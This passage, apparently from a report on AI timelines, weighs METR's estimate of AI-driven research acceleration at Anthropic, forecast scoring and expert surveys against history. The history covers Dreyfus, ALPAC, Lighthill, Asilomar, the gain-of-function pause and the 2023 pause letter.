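Research also depends on computing power, so it speeds up less than the researchers do. Kwa estimates the overall speedup with a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises the researchers' speedup to the power of 0.55. A factor of 2.8 for researchers becomes 1.8 for research, and Rush's numbers give only 1.3. The same count of code is therefore compatible with a large or modest acceleration. By this formula, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research.

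Applying the same steps to the later figure of 45 times gives a factor of 6.7 for researchers and about 2.8 for research. That is well above METR's estimate of the total acceleration at Anthropic, let alone AI's share of it. The baselines differ a little, and Kwa's method is less reliable for such a large increase, but the mismatch suggests that much of the extra code adds little to research, or that code matters less to research than the model assumes.

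Data from other companies show a similar pattern. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites figures from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per batch of changes had all grown several times faster than output.

Kwa's calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made the non-coding work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate for researchers would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Counting code can therefore understate acceleration as well as overstate it, although the objections about low-value code seem more serious at the moment.

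### What outsiders can check

Someone outside these companies who wanted to reassess progress would find the evidence very uneven:

| Evidence | What outsiders have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| METR's developer trials | The full data from both trials | A trial that works with current tools |
| Scores of released models | Results that other testers can often repeat | The date when the company's staff began using each model |
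| Scores of unreleased models | METR's analysis of Anthropic's scores | The models themselves, which METR didn't test either |
| Share of research led by AI | Anthropic's percentages | An independent check of the ratings |
| Causes of the acceleration | METR's judgment | Most of the evidence behind it |
| Division of computing power between capabilities and safety | Anthropic's own figures | An outside check, which METR had planned until Anthropic dropped it |

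Anthropic controlled what METR could see and publish. METR says the access exceeded its expectations, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies. Conflicts of interest are also hard to avoid when so few people can do this work. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

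A reassessment with legal powers to demand documents could fill many of the gaps in the table. It would still have to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which the company's records can't show because it didn't happen. An experiment could help, such as withholding a company's newest internal model from a random half of its projects for a month and comparing the results. Staff would probably dislike this as much as METR's developers did, and a month may be too short for better research to show up in better models.

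Halting research wouldn't make it easier to measure how much AI speeds it up, because examiners could study old records but not observe a lab's current rate of progress. METR did its assessment while Anthropic kept working, and METR's best evidence for a lasting change came from the newest models.

The remaining uncertainty is large for planning purposes. Even after seeing the redacted evidence, METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Progress that would have taken ten years at the old pace would take nearly eight years at 1.3 times that pace and a little over three at 3 times, even if AI never sped up research any further.

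## Forecasts and expert surveys

The finance ministry's decision began with a 0.3 probability that AGI is near, and no benchmark produces that number. Someone has to estimate it by weighing time horizons that double every few months against poor results on real office work and a very uncertain estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up. A forecast expresses that judgment in a form that a ministry can use and others can check later. It doesn't add new evidence, so a hundred forecasters who have all read the same report may together know little more than one of them.

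### How to score a forecast

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, about 14 years before that deadline. The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Given that result, a forecast of 81% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49.

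Forecasters get the best expected score under this formula by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 30% chance, and says so, has an expected score of 0.21. If they say 50% to look less extreme, they can expect a worse score of 0.25. But a single question can't distinguish skill from luck, since a person who says 81% about everything also does well on the Millennium question. Scorers need many questions, and they also check calibration, meaning whether about 30% of the events that someone rated at 30% happened.

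Researchers can backtest an extrapolation method by fitting it to older data and checking how well it predicts newer data they already have. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods using 38 models in order of release. The best method's typical error was about eight percentage points. But backtesting can't reveal a change that hasn't happened yet, and the researchers warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for the new practice of running models for longer on each task.

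Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are very hard to score because its arrival would happen at most once, perhaps decades from now, and people may not agree that it has happened. Forecasters can only build a track record on nearer-term questions and hope that their skill carries over to AGI.

### What AI researchers expect

People have polled AI researchers for over fifty years. In 1972, most participants at a London lecture series thought human-level AI was at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

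The largest modern surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 1,714 of the answers went into its main forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a combined forecast of a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, which had given 2060. A separate survey from late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), had also given 2060.

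These dates look more exact than they are. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. An analyst then fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment calls.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, ran a survey for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question did not cover when AGI might arrive, though people often quote the result as evidence that it is far off. It also did not define "current approaches", so someone who regards large teams of agents, or much heavier use of reinforcement learning, as a new approach could have answered "unlikely"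 and still expected AGI by 2030.

Researchers' views on the pace of research may have shifted more than their forecasts of when AGI will arrive. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, neither faster nor slower progress won a majority. In a 2025 survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. These figures don't establish a trend, because a person can reject maximum speed without wanting to slow down, but they make it hard to claim that only a fringe of the field wants a slower pace.

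### The expert panel with a median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to see when they change their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on its panel (LEAP), covers 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. The institute also surveys superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and members of the public.

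The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the eighth wave of its panel survey, conducted in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

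These probabilities are conditional. Multiplying them by the 80% chance that the condition holds gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the panel's overall 50% date is some years after 2050.

The same survey wave gives a reason to doubt these dates. The median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours. If 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons, they would reach eight hours around October 2026 at the recent rate, or around February 2027 at the older one. The experts' forecast seems to have been about three years too late on a question close to their own field. That doesn't mean 2050 is off by the same amount, because software is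 one of AI's strongest areas and the definition of AGI covers every office job.

The panel's forecasts also change slowly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9.

LEAP's tenth wave, from about August 2026, covered the possible benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that rapid progress could bring, among other things, over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate and ten more years of life expectancy. Anyone who takes Bostrom's worry about deaths during a delay seriously would see postponing these benefits as a drawback of slowing down.

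### Every task, or every occupation

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some survey respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when every occupation would become fully automatable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports forecasts of a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

The 69-year gap makes little sense if taken literally. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about feasibility. One possible cause is that AI Impacts first asked the second group to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone picturing a surgeon or a priest may well give a later date than someone thinking of "tasks" in general.

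Changes between surveys with the same wording are probably more informative than either forecast date. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier.

Wording can also mislead the people who publish a survey. In its first LEAP results, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. It had asked them what share of the panel would say that the scenario had come about. A forecaster who is sure that rapid progress won't happen, but expects a quarter of the panel to think it has, would answer 25%. The comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it corrected the claim after readers objected.

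### Where forecasters expected too little

In an earlier tournament on long-term risks, superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well. Both underestimated AI progress but clearly outperformed educated members of the public.

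The pattern continued. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts by various groups with 18 months of results. Todd belongs to LEAP, and the first two rows below show Todd's own forecasts, which were higher than most people's.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
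| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The least accurate forecasts were in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers, and Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI solved one 21 months after the survey. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, giving him a Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

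Todd blames two habits. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also treated a benchmark score's rise from 2% to 4% as almost no progress, although the score had doubled and another doubling or two would make the progress obvious to everyone.

Most of these questions concern tasks that a computer can grade, and AI improves fastest on such tasks. The revenue figures are a useful exception because they measure what customers paid.

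### Where forecasters expected too much

The overly optimistic forecasts are older and more famous. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. After several rounds of such promises, funding and respect for the field collapsed in what researchers call AI winters. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), this made academics wary of predictions, which may partly explain why their later forecasts were too cautious.

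AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known public predictions. By September 2026 it had graded five, and four had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code in 2025.

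The site selects the most attention-getting predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Some predictions also missed by much more than others. Amodei's figure came true at Anthropic in September 2026, about a year late, whereas hospitals still employ radiologists. Todd's rule of thumb is that things company leaders say will happen in six months tend to take six to 18 months.

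People who follow the measurements closely have also expected progress too soon. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported having seen good arguments that METR's 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than those arguments suggested.

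The economic forecasts were the most accurate. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. That matters more for the ministry's unemployment plans than the errors on FrontierMath do, but the errors on coding and mathematics are the more relevant warning for its plans against cyberattacks.

### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story of how AI might automate AI research and become superhuman within a few years. It has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later because their forecasts had a long tail of later dates. Critics still treat the title as a prediction that is bound to fail.

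Todd reports, citing the authors' August 2026 update, that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years after publication would take 27 to 34 months. The authors underestimated revenue. They forecast that the largest AI company would be earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion. Because the authors assessed their own forecast and the scenario's hardest steps are still to come, its accuracy over the first 17 months is only moderate evidence about the rest. Even so, few detailed forecasts from early 2025 have been as accurate.

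Their dates first moved later and then came back:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 most likely, medians somewhat later |
| About January 2026 | AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that a company would keep over the best human AI researchers | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
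| November 2026 | The same | All the authors: probably during 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the April change came mostly from faster growth in METR's horizons and from how impressive they found Claude Opus 4.6. The November change came mostly from METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. They work at the AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the organization has since proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040.

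METR's figures imply that AI has made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the model was wrong, and most of their revised methods now give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028.

The model may well be wrong, but the measurement may be too. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 or 3. If AI were responsible for 80% of the increase, the AI factor would be about 1.2 in the first case and more than 2 in the second. When a noisy measurement gives a value that seemed very unlikely beforehand, noise usually accounts for some of the surprise, so a forecaster who treats 1.7 as exact will probably overcorrect.

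In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) makes the more basic objection that METR measured progress towards automating AI research but did not address whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. Excelling in other fields may require data that takes a long time to collect. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused much of the acceleration. Both points seem right, though an AI that could replace the best AI researchers would be alarming even if it were bad at other work.

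Other well-known people also changed their forecasts that month. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many of these forecasters were responding to the same METR report, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks.

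### Using forecasts that are decades apart

The forecasts from LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project differ by more than twenty years. Definitions can't explain much of the gap here, because both forecasts concern nearly all office work. Timing explains a little of it, since the LEAP experts answered in spring 2026, before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's assessment.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that when growth may be exponential or faster, small uncertainties become enormous, and a median may not be very informative for decisions. The ministry needs the probability that AGI arrives early, which it can estimate without settling which forecasters are right. In the earlier example, preparing costs $20 billion and prevents a loss of $100 billion, so it is worthwhile whenever the probability that AGI is near exceeds 20%. Suppose that "near"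 means before 2028, that a forecaster in the LEAP camp would say 5%, and that the AI Futures Project says 50%. The ministry should then prepare if it gives the project's view more than a third of the weight, which it could do even if it thinks the project is probably wrong.

### Yudkowsky's argument that there will be no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2017 that no agreed signal would announce AGI in time. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but groups of three reported it only 38% of the time, because the students saw that the others looked calm and stayed calm themselves.

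On Yudkowsky's account, a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving the room socially acceptable. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. The essay then argues that AGI will have no equivalent:

1. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before achieving it.
2. Researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels with current tools, and it will feel hard until shortly before the end.
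3. Each new advance will therefore be arguable. Some people will call it a sign of AGI, and others will explain why it isn't.
4. So a person who waits for the field to agree will wait until it is too late.

In 2017, Yudkowsky argued that a lack of alarm was poor evidence that AGI was far off, but he didn't claim that it was near. His essay describes asking a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years, and getting mostly silence. By October 2026, according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, it was even harder to find a concrete task that researchers felt sure would stay out of AI's reach for long. Some of them expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

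Yudkowsky's argument is weakened by its choice of examples. Wright was too pessimistic, but Simon was too optimistic, and someone who followed Yudkowsky's advice in 1965 would have spent sixty years preparing. A rule to act now, whatever the evidence, can't guide policy, because it is the same in every decade and doesn't specify how much to spend.

I think this reply defeats a careless version of the argument and leaves a narrower one standing.

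The narrower version is only that agreement among experts is a bad trigger. A ministry could still use other triggers, such as a measured horizon or a measured acceleration, and write down in advance which results would make it spend more or less. People can dispute these triggers too, as they did over whether Anthropic's acceleration was 1.97 or 2, but they can settle an argument about a number faster than one about whether AGI is near.

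In 2026 many insiders raised an alarm. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that Altman agreed in September with Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Axios reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks for the means to slow down together, was signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies.

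More than a thousand people signed a public warning while most experts still thought AGI was years away. This counts against a strong reading of Yudkowsky's essay, on which people would keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. It is not known whether they signed in time.

The alarm didn't produce agreement about when AGI would arrive, even among people who had seen the same evidence. LEAP's median forecast was 2050 that spring, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in October, and Tadepalli and many others rejected the 2027 dates in November. Most of the people raising the alarm didn't claim to know when AGI would arrive. They were worried about losing control of systems that were improving quickly, a concern that doesn't depend on a specific date.

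The events of 2026 also showed that an AI company that slows down first may lose its customers and its lead. The US administration made the same argument about China. The smoke experiment leaves out this risk, because a student loses nothing by being the first to leave when a fire alarm sounds. The risk would remain even if everyone believed the signal.

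## What happened when research was halted or formally reassessed before

When forecasts are decades apart, an obvious next step is to commission a review of the field, or to stop work until one is finished. People have tried both. Between 1964 and 1973, three organisations in the US and Britain commissioned reviews of AI or part of it. Biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974 to assess the danger, and the US government stopped funding some other biology experiments in 2014. In 2023, an open letter called for AI companies to pause, but they did not.

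### Dreyfus's review for RAND

RAND, a US research organisation, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate its new AI programme. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND found him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. Dreyfus gave a talk at RAND in August 1964, and his paper came out in December 1965.

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reviewed published results in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that early, dramatic success was usually followed by unexpected difficulties. In 1957, Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960, the chess program he had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

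Dreyfus also checked a claim that a geometry program had found a proof the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The proof was already known around the year 300. OpenAI made much the same mistake with the Erdős problems six decades later.

Dreyfus complained that nobody had taken stock of the field, and urged people to do so before they invested more time and money. He argued that a chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece, whereas a program has to search through possibilities whose number quickly becomes enormous. He concluded that digital computers were already close to their limits in such areas, and that further progress would need an entirely different kind of machine, with the brain as the only existing prototype. Until then, he proposed that people and computers work together, with the person spotting what matters and the computer calculating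 the details.

AI researchers were furious. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft reply by Seymour Papert of MIT, has a chapter called "Liars?" about the accusation that Simon had hidden the difficulties. In 1967, an MIT chess program beat Dreyfus. The review cost little, though, and doesn't seem to have reduced the field's funding, since US military money for AI continued into the 1970s.

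### ALPAC and machine translation

The US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had supported machine translation for about a decade, mainly to read Russian science. In October 1963 they asked for expert advice, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. The committee first met in April 1964 and submitted its report 16 months later.

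ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) addressed a much narrower question than Dreyfus had. Most of the money was meant to produce cheaper, faster or better translations soon, so the committee assessed whether it did.

- *Quality.* In a test with physics texts, people reading raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people reading a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After a human editor had corrected the output, the gaps were 3%, 11% and 13%.
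- *Cost.* A project at Georgetown University had to use human editors after eight years of work. The edited translations took slightly longer than ordinary human ones and cost more.
- *Need.* About 500 translators were looking for work through the government employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

The committee also noticed that a 1954 demonstration had produced more readable English than systems did ten years later. The demonstration used simple, selected sentences, which made the problem look nearly solved.

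ALPAC concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It thought a sudden success very unlikely, but admitted that nobody could rule one out. It favoured continuing the research for the sake of science, and it also supported more modest tools, such as computer-made glossaries of the technical terms in a text. In a German experiment, translators without such a glossary needed 66% more time on average than translators who had one.

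Before the report came out, reviewers at the Academy feared that people who read it in isolation would cut research on language and computers altogether, so Pierce added a recommendation to spend $2.5–3 million a year on that research. The fear was reasonable because, as Hutchins (1996) points out, most funded research on language processing at the time was aimed at full-scale machine translation, so a verdict against translation affected nearly the whole field.

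Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a small number of US institutions still had translation projects, and wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose". ALPAC's role in this decline is less clear. The translation company Pangeanic argues that people exaggerate the report's effect, because some American projects continued. The decline had also begun before the report. Dreyfus mentions that Harvard's computing laboratory had already dropped its work on Russian after one of its researchers, Anthony Oettinger, called the outlook "grim". Oettinger then sat on the committee, which suggests that at least one member had made up his mind beforehand.

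### Lighthill and British AI

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and researchers in Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician with no background in AI, for an independent view of the field. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished in July 1972. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments by four other scientists.

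The survey divides AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them, mostly work on robots and general problem-solving programs. Lighthill found respectable but disappointing results in the first two areas. He judged that the bridge was failing, which raised doubts about whether AI was a coherent field.

The main technical reason Lighthill gave was the combinatorial explosion. If each side in a chess game has 30 legal moves at every turn, a program that looks four moves ahead has to consider 30⁴ = 810,000 lines of play, and one that looks six moves ahead, 729 million. Faster computers hardly help against growth like that. He also saw that programs did well only when people had built in a lot of knowledge about one narrow subject, and inferred that a program that could converse about toy blocks on a table wouldn't extend to the wider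 world.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that the bridge was in fact basic research and that the other two areas could hardly flourish without it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, criticized the survey in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, observing that Lighthill had listed many authors but no specific papers.

The survey's independence is also in doubt. The council worried about the price of American computers, and Bushell (2025) writes in *Brain boxes* that Lighthill was steered quite strongly on what to find. Bushell's source is Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), a history that treats the affair as a dispute about how research relates to practical applications. Some AI researchers objected to the result, but Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, sided with Lighthill.

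Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, and confidence in the field took almost a decade to return. The next attempt at a major programme followed a meeting in September 1982. Lighthill's survey had this large effect even though it took only two months, included no detailed, costed recommendations, and was described by Lighthill himself as a "highly personal view". Geoffrey Hinton, who had started a doctorate under Longuet-Higgins in 1972, later left for the United States after failing to find funding in Britain, and did much of the work on neural networks that today's AI is built on.

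### Right about the methods, less right about the limits

Dreyfus was right about the state of the art and wrong about its prospects. Many people say the same of the other two reviews, but that is too harsh.

| Judgment | What happened |
|---|---|
| Dreyfus: digital computers can make only limited progress at chess without a human-like grasp of the whole board | Wrong. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, mostly by searching |
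| ALPAC: no machine translation of general scientific text in the immediate future | Right. It took decades |
| Lighthill: reading handwriting appears completely out of reach | Wrong. Neural networks were reading bank cheques in the 1990s |
| Lighthill: general systems that learn from a large body of knowledge are unrealistic in the 20th century | Right. Large language models came about 20 years into the next one |

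Wollowski (2024) notes in *Alchemy and AI* that neural networks now outperform people in all of Dreyfus's four areas except problem solving. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make that exception hard to defend.

Dreyfus has a partial defence. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later described two schools of AI, one that manipulated symbols by logic and one that simulated neurons and learned from examples. The 1965 paper mostly attacked the first school, and the second succeeded. But Dreyfus had good evidence only that some methods were stuck, and concluded that digital computers were unsuitable. The second school's neural networks run on digital computers.

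A reviewer today could easily repeat this mistake. The doubts in the AAAI survey, for instance, are also about current methods, and someone may already be working on a better one.

The optimists' predictions were much less accurate than the reviewers'. Respected scientists wrote to Lighthill that machines might have human-scale general intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. But the British council seems to have been wrong to treat slow progress as a reason to stop basic research, because a field whose main results are more than 25 years away still needs someone to do the early work.

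ALPAC could also safely dismiss the possibility of sudden success in one sentence. If good machine translation had arrived in 1967, the government would have saved some money and a few hundred translators would have had to find other work. None of the three reviews had to cover what would happen if the research succeeded and nobody was ready.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium and Asilomar

In 1971, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. Within a few years, new techniques had made it much easier to combine DNA from different organisms, producing what is called recombinant DNA.

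In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues, as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The request was voluntary, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The halt lasted about seven months, until about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume.

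The conference agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary good practice. Riskier ones needed special laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside the lab, and scientists were to postpone the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

The moratorium produced hardly any evidence about the danger. People at Asilomar ranked the risks of the experiments by judgment, and they probably had no alternative, because nobody could find out whether bacteria carrying tumour-virus DNA were dangerous without making some.

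The evidence came after work had resumed. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists working in a maximum-security laboratory put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into weakened *E. coli*, then gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria hardly ever caused an infection and were far less dangerous than the virus. NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1979 and again in the following years. The first rules rested on educated guesses, but they allowed the experiments that replaced those guesses with evidence. In terms of the decision models, scientists learned much more by doing than by waiting, though they did it under containment.

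Researchers lost seven months on the two kinds of experiment and several years on some work with tumour viruses, and laboratories paid for containment that mostly turned out to be unnecessary. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the moratorium had been a mistake. But nobody knew in 1974 that the experiments were safe, and seven months was a fairly small loss in exchange for a way to check.

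Grace counts the moratorium among many cases in which people held back a valuable technology over concerns about safety or ethics. She suggests that AI researchers could similarly agree on precautions for well-defined future situations, including when to stop a line of work.

### The gain-of-function funding pause

Gain-of-function research changes a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, usually to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. In 2011, two research groups announced that they had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. After a public outcry, leading flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

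In 2014, staff at a US federal agency were potentially exposed to live anthrax, and a flu sample turned out to contain deadly bird flu. After these laboratory accidents, the White House stopped new federal funding on October 17 for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects at first, and NIH later let roughly half of them continue.

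A federal advisory board on biosecurity led the assessment, and NIH paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to analyse the risks and benefits. The firm's report, about 1,000 pages long, mainly compared modified viruses with natural ones, because there was too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate the chance of a pandemic directly. In May 2016, the board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The pause ended on December 19, 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them.

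The new rules rested partly on the assessment, which helped identify the most worrying experiments. But the framework gave reviewers no numerical threshold for deciding whether a project's benefits justified its risks. They reviewed only a handful of projects over the next several years. The first pause didn't settle the matter, and in May 2025 an executive order again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy.

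The assessment was a desk study, and the consultants could have written the same report while the experiments went on. The halt helped mainly by removing the chance of an accident in those particular projects during the review. It probably also pushed officials to finish, though they still took 38 months. But researchers lost up to three years of work on viruses that might cause the next pandemic.

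### What the 2023 letter asked for

On March 22, 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose it if companies didn't agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The letter also asked for longer-term measures, such as public money for safety research and government tracking of large collections of computing power.

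More than 30,000 people signed, for different reasons. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, worried that people would lose control of AI. Gary Marcus, who thought language models were unreliable and overrated, worried about misinformation. Daron Acemoglu, the economist behind the model of gradual adoption, had written mostly about how automation affects workers. Elon Musk signed in the same month that he incorporated a new AI company, xAI, so some critics suspected he wanted time to catch up.

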